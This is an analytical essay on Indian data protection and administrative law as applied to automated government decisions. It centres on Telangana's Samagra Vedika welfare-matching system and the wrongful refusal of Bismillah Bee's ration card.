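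Part of the case rests on evidence that privacy notices don't work. In one study that Burman cites, people installing software spent a median of six seconds on the licence agreement. In another, only about two in every thousand online software shoppers opened the agreement. These findings are good reasons to doubt a law built on notice and consent, but weaker reasons for a narrow law, because if people can't protect themselves by reading notices, a legislature might equally decide to ban some uses of data outright.

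Joshi sees credit scoring as an example of the law opening up personal data to industry. Burman, by contrast, argues that strict limits on reusing data could stop lenders from reaching people who have never had a bank loan, a real drawback that Joshi's article doesn't consider. But Burman's alternative depends on people being able to show that they have been harmed. If a lender turns someone down because of a model trained on old social media posts, that person may never find out that the posts mattered, and so would have no grounds for a complaint.

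## Automated decisions and the limits of data protection law

Government departments also use software to decide who gets a benefit, and Joshi has written more about these public systems than about data protection itself. In the 2022 chapter, Joshi argues that data protection law should inform how India regulates them but is "not sufficient". Administrative law, not data protection law, governs whether an official had the power to make a decision, thought about it properly and heard the person concerned. Joshi thinks Indian lawyers and judges have neglected these questions.

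Joshi had already tried to establish how widely the government uses such software. The AI Observatory's catalogue covers more than 70 systems, from predictive policing in Delhi to welfare software in Telangana, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Its case studies include facial recognition by the police and Aarogya Setu, a Covid contact-tracing app that affected who could travel. The project proposed legal requirements for transparency and accountability, so that outsiders could check the systems and hold agencies and companies responsible for harm. A catalogue can't show how often the systems go wrong, though, and the proposals are too general for a legislature to enact, while the 2022 chapter is more specific.

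### Automated decisions in the data protection texts

In 2018 the Srikrishna Committee rejected a right to object to automated decisions. It accepted that these decisions could be discriminatory but doubted that human review was always the answer, and preferred to make data fiduciaries check their own systems. The doubt is reasonable, since human reviewers can be prejudiced too. But software also makes simple mistakes. If it confuses someone's file with a stranger's, a person needs to look at the file, and an audit for discrimination may not help.

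The 2019 Bill defined profiling as processing that analyses or predicts a person's behaviour, attributes or interests. The Bill required a significant data fiduciary to assess the risks before large-scale profiling and send the assessment to the Data Protection Authority, which could stop the processing or attach conditions. The Bill's list of harms included losing a benefit because of an "evaluative decision", and people could claim compensation for harm. They would have had to show that the data fiduciary broke one of the Bill's rules, because a bad decision was not in itself a breach.

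The Joint Parliamentary Committee added a duty to publish information about the fairness of the algorithm or method used to process personal data, but it did not define fairness. A lender might call its model fair because it is equally accurate for every caste, while a rejected applicant might object that it turns down one caste far more often.

Parliament left all of this out of the 2023 Act except the impact assessment, which it weakened. Section 8(3) requires a data fiduciary to keep personal data complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use the data to make a decision that affects the person. A department would therefore have to record a family's income correctly, but it could still use that figure in a bad formula. Section 9 bans tracking and behavioural monitoring of children, subject to exceptions.

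Section 10 applies only to significant data fiduciaries, which the government will choose. The government could choose a welfare department but does not have to. These fiduciaries must appoint an independent auditor and carry out periodic impact assessments. Under MeitY's 2025 Rules, the assessment and audit take place every year and the main findings go to the Data Protection Board. The Rules do not require anyone to publish the findings, or to finish an assessment before starting to use a system.

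Rule 13(3) is the only one of these rules to mention algorithms. It requires significant data fiduciaries to check that "algorithmic software" is unlikely to endanger people's rights. The rule covers software for "hosting, display, uploading, modification, publishing, transmission, storage, updating or sharing" of data. That list seems written for social media platforms, and it omits using data to reach a decision. A lawyer could argue that a welfare system "shares" or "modifies" data, but the drafters could easily have included decisions.

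European law has the right that the Srikrishna Committee rejected. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation protects people from decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a statute authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A statute that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

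The word "solely" seriously limits Article 22, because agencies can usually point to an official who signed the decision. The EU's Court of Justice eased this limit in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An Indian version of Article 22 would improve on the 2023 Act, although a state could still pass a statute to authorise its system.

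### Joshi's alternative

Indian administrative law is mostly judge-made. It draws on English precedents and on the constitutional right to equality (Article 14), which the courts interpret as forbidding arbitrary state action. Joshi applies several rules of administrative law to three government systems, with mixed results.

When Parliament gives officials a power, it must also give them some guidance on how to use it. Joshi applies this requirement to faceless tax assessment, a scheme introduced in 2019 under which taxpayers do not meet the officials who examine their returns. A 2020 amendment provides for one algorithm to allocate cases at random and another to examine draft tax orders, using "suitable technological tools, including artificial intelligence and machine learning". The statute doesn't specify what factors the tools may consider, so Joshi argues that it may be too vague to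 be valid. A challenge on this ground would be hard to win, because the precedent Joshi cites struck down a criminal offence about online speech, and courts are usually less strict about tax administration. The amendment also states the tools' purpose, which is to make better use of resources and reduce officials' discretion.

Officials who have discretion must exercise it. In 2015 the Election Commission began matching voter lists against Aadhaar records to remove duplicates. Joshi cites a news report that 3 million people in Telangana were struck off. A petition in the Telangana High Court put the figure at almost 2.7 million there and 1.9 million in Andhra Pradesh. Joshi infers from the numbers and the timetable that officials could not have considered each name and probably accepted the software's results, a tendency known as automation bias. The inference is plausible, but the chapter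 doesn't set out the calculation or separate deletions that the software suggested from routine ones, such as those of voters who had died.

A court might also accept that a human made the final decision. Joshi discusses *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a computer-generated risk score because they were only considering it, not relying on it. The case was about sentencing, though the chapter says bail. Joshi objects that the court never clearly explained the difference between considering a score and relying on it.

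A decision must also rest on relevant facts. India's public health insurance scheme for poor households, launched in 2018, uses machine learning to flag suspicious claims. A flag can trigger an investigation, and the scheme may then reject the claim. Joshi suggests that a court could find the rejection unreasonable if the software used people's social media activity or had learned to associate a disability with fraud. Both examples are hypothetical, and outsiders can't tell whether the system does anything similar because the government has not published how it works.

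Two more rules come from natural justice. Under the rule against bias, a claimant need only show that bias was reasonably likely. Software trained on past decisions can reproduce prejudices about caste or gender, but Joshi admits that this is hard to show without access to the system. The right to a fair hearing includes notice, a chance to see and answer the evidence and, in some cases, reasons for the decision. An official who doesn't know how the software reached its result will struggle to give reasons.

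The fair hearing rule has worked best so far. High courts set aside faceless tax assessments that officials had made without a hearing, and in 2022 Parliament changed the law so that taxpayers who ask for a hearing get one by video. The lack of a hearing was enough for the taxpayers to win, so they didn't need to understand the algorithm.

Drawing on the American scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, Joshi also warns that buying software can hand policy choices to private firms. Suppose a welfare department buys a program that compares names across databases. Someone has to decide how similar two names must be before the program treats them as the same person. A loose setting catches more ineligible claimants but also cuts off more eligible ones. People could object to that choice if the department put it in published rules, but a contractor can make it in the code without the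 department realising there was a choice. Mulligan and Bamberger therefore want public input and expert deliberation when agencies buy such systems. Amnesty International (2024) adds that private procurement makes the systems harder for journalists and campaigners to investigate.

### Samagra Vedika and a refused ration card

Telangana's Samagra Vedika system does this kind of matching. A company called Posidex built it in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, and by 2018 the state was using it for most welfare schemes. It combines records from up to 30 databases into a profile of each resident. A family can't have a food ration card if it owns a car, so the system looks for a vehicle registered to someone in the family. Because names and addresses vary between databases, the system uses machine learning to judge which records belong to the same person.

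The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the system's mistake in Bismillah Bee's case. Her family was officially classed as poor and could buy rice at one rupee a kilogram, against a market price of about 40. The state cancelled their card in 2016, left her renewal application unanswered for years and refused it in 2021 because the system had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Her husband died of cancer that year. With the help of ASEEM, a local non-profit, she traced the car's real owner. Officials accepted the mistake but then told her that the family's income was too high, which the investigation found was untrue. She still had no card in January 2024.

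The Reporters' Collective, an Indian news organisation, credits the investigation to Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi (2024). Shrivastava (2024) explains in *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)* that the team based its hypothesis partly on Joshi's earlier research. The investigation is therefore not independent confirmation of Joshi's argument, though it is good evidence for it.

The team spent more than two years on the project, reported from three states and filed over 50 requests under the Right to Information Act. It hoped to inspect the source code, but Telangana refused, saying Posidex had rights over it. The reporters instead visited families and compiled error figures from court and state assembly documents.

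Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019, but it only began using Samagra Vedika for food rations in 2016, as a pilot, so the system can't have caused all of the cancellations. A Deccan Chronicle report cites records of only 411,306 cancellations since the state was formed, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. After the Supreme Court ordered checks, 491,899 people applied for re-verification. By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%.

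According to the investigation, the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards. But that is a share of the processed applications, and families with a good case were probably more likely to apply. Those 15,471 cards are about 0.8% of all 1.9 million cancelled cards. The true error rate could be well above 0.8%, since most of the applications were still pending and some eligible families may never have applied. Officials have said that the system links a house or vehicle to the wrong person in under 5% of cases, but even if they are right, that could mean errors for up to 50,000 in every million families.

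### What Bismillah Bee could claim

If the same thing happened after May 2027, her best argument under the 2023 Act would rest on the accuracy duty in section 8(3). The original records may both have been correct, since one man pulled a rickshaw and the other owned a car, but the combined record was false. Because officials used that false record for a decision that affected her, the department would probably have breached the section.

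Her own rights are less certain. If the department relied on a notified database instead of her consent, she may be unable to demand a correction. The record also described her husband. The Act, as published on India Code, lets people nominate someone to exercise their rights after they die, but he would have had to nominate her before his death. She could argue that a file listing her household as owning a car is also data about her.

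The state might also invoke section 17(1)(c), which exempts data processing for detecting offences or "contravention of any law". It could argue that checking for ineligible cardholders falls under this exemption. If the courts agreed, neither the accuracy duty nor the right to correction would apply to much of the software that states use against welfare fraud.

The 2025 Rules would require the department to tell her that it was using her data under section 7(b) and give her someone to contact. It wouldn't have to mention the car. If she complained, the department could take up to 90 days to respond, and the Board another six months or more to complete its inquiry. The Board could impose a penalty if it considered the breach significant, and could probably order the department to correct the record, but it could not decide who is entitled to food. Correcting the record would not have solved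 her problem, because the officials who admitted the mistake found another reason to refuse her.

Administrative law covers the refusal itself. Before refusing her, the department should have told her about the car and given her a chance to reply. Another man's car is irrelevant to whether she is poor. Telangana's procedure let officials depart from the system's result if they gave reasons and evidence, so an official who treated the result as final failed to use that discretion. A court could quash the refusal, including the finding on income, and order a fresh decision.

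### What the courts and the state have done

SQ Masood, an activist who works with ASEEM, brought a public interest case about the cancellations, but the Telangana High Court declined to hear it. He appealed, and in April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered field checks of all the cancelled cards. The state had given families no notice or hearing and had not visited their homes, according to The Hindu's *Supreme Court slams Telangana for 'en masse' cancellation*. The News Minute reported that the judges thought the state should have been more cautious. Neither report suggests that the judges needed to examine the software.

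A claimant can prove that no one sent a notice or visited the house, which is a good answer to the objection that claimants can't prove bias in a system they are not allowed to inspect. The objection does hold for Joshi's rule against bias, which will be of little use until the law requires more disclosure.

The objection that courts are slow is harder to answer. Three months after the Supreme Court's order, the state had processed only 42% of the applications. In November 2023 the High Court held that another woman, Maher Bee, was eligible for a card, but only when the state next issued new ones. The system had listed her family as owning a car, though her husband is paralysed in one leg and can't drive. Joshi expects the higher courts to lead the legal response, which seems too optimistic when people need food this month. It would be better for a statute to require notice and a home visit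 before officials withdraw a benefit, so that families don't have to sue one at a time.

Telangana seems to be moving the other way. In May 2026 its chief minister, Revanth Reddy, ordered a "unified card" for every resident, backed by AI-based profiling, according to News On AIR's *Telangana CM orders officials to create "one stop multi purpose Unified Card"* (2026). One aim is to remove the "human interface" from welfare. In July, ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the government to shelve the plan. South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop 'illegal' unified card plan* (2026) lists their other demands, including an audit of Samagra Vedika, human review before anyone loses a benefit, and compliance with the Supreme Court's order, which they say the state has not carried out.

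The groups also noted that the new system would use death certificates to remove people from the pension rolls automatically. There is a reasonable case for this, but records can be wrong. Rebelo (2025), in *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*, describes a family database in Haryana that marked living people as dead. According to The Reporters' Collective, 44,050 of the 63,353 pensioners whom Haryana had removed were eligible.

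The best argument for automation is that the old system was bad too. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's IT department, told the investigators that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. Joshi accepts that software can make administration more efficient and consistent. A poor family facing an official who wants a bribe might well prefer that a computer decide. Nobody has published an error rate for the old checks, so no one can say which system wrongly excluded more people. Telangana also has not released data to support its claims about accuracy and savings.

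David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, points out that a state that has paid for a fraud-detection system needs to find enough fraud to justify the cost. This gives it a reason to tolerate more false matches. Telangana could keep most of the savings by using the software only to choose which families to visit. Visits would cost money and leave some room for bribery, but an official who went to Bismillah Bee's house would have found no car and 13 people living in three rooms.
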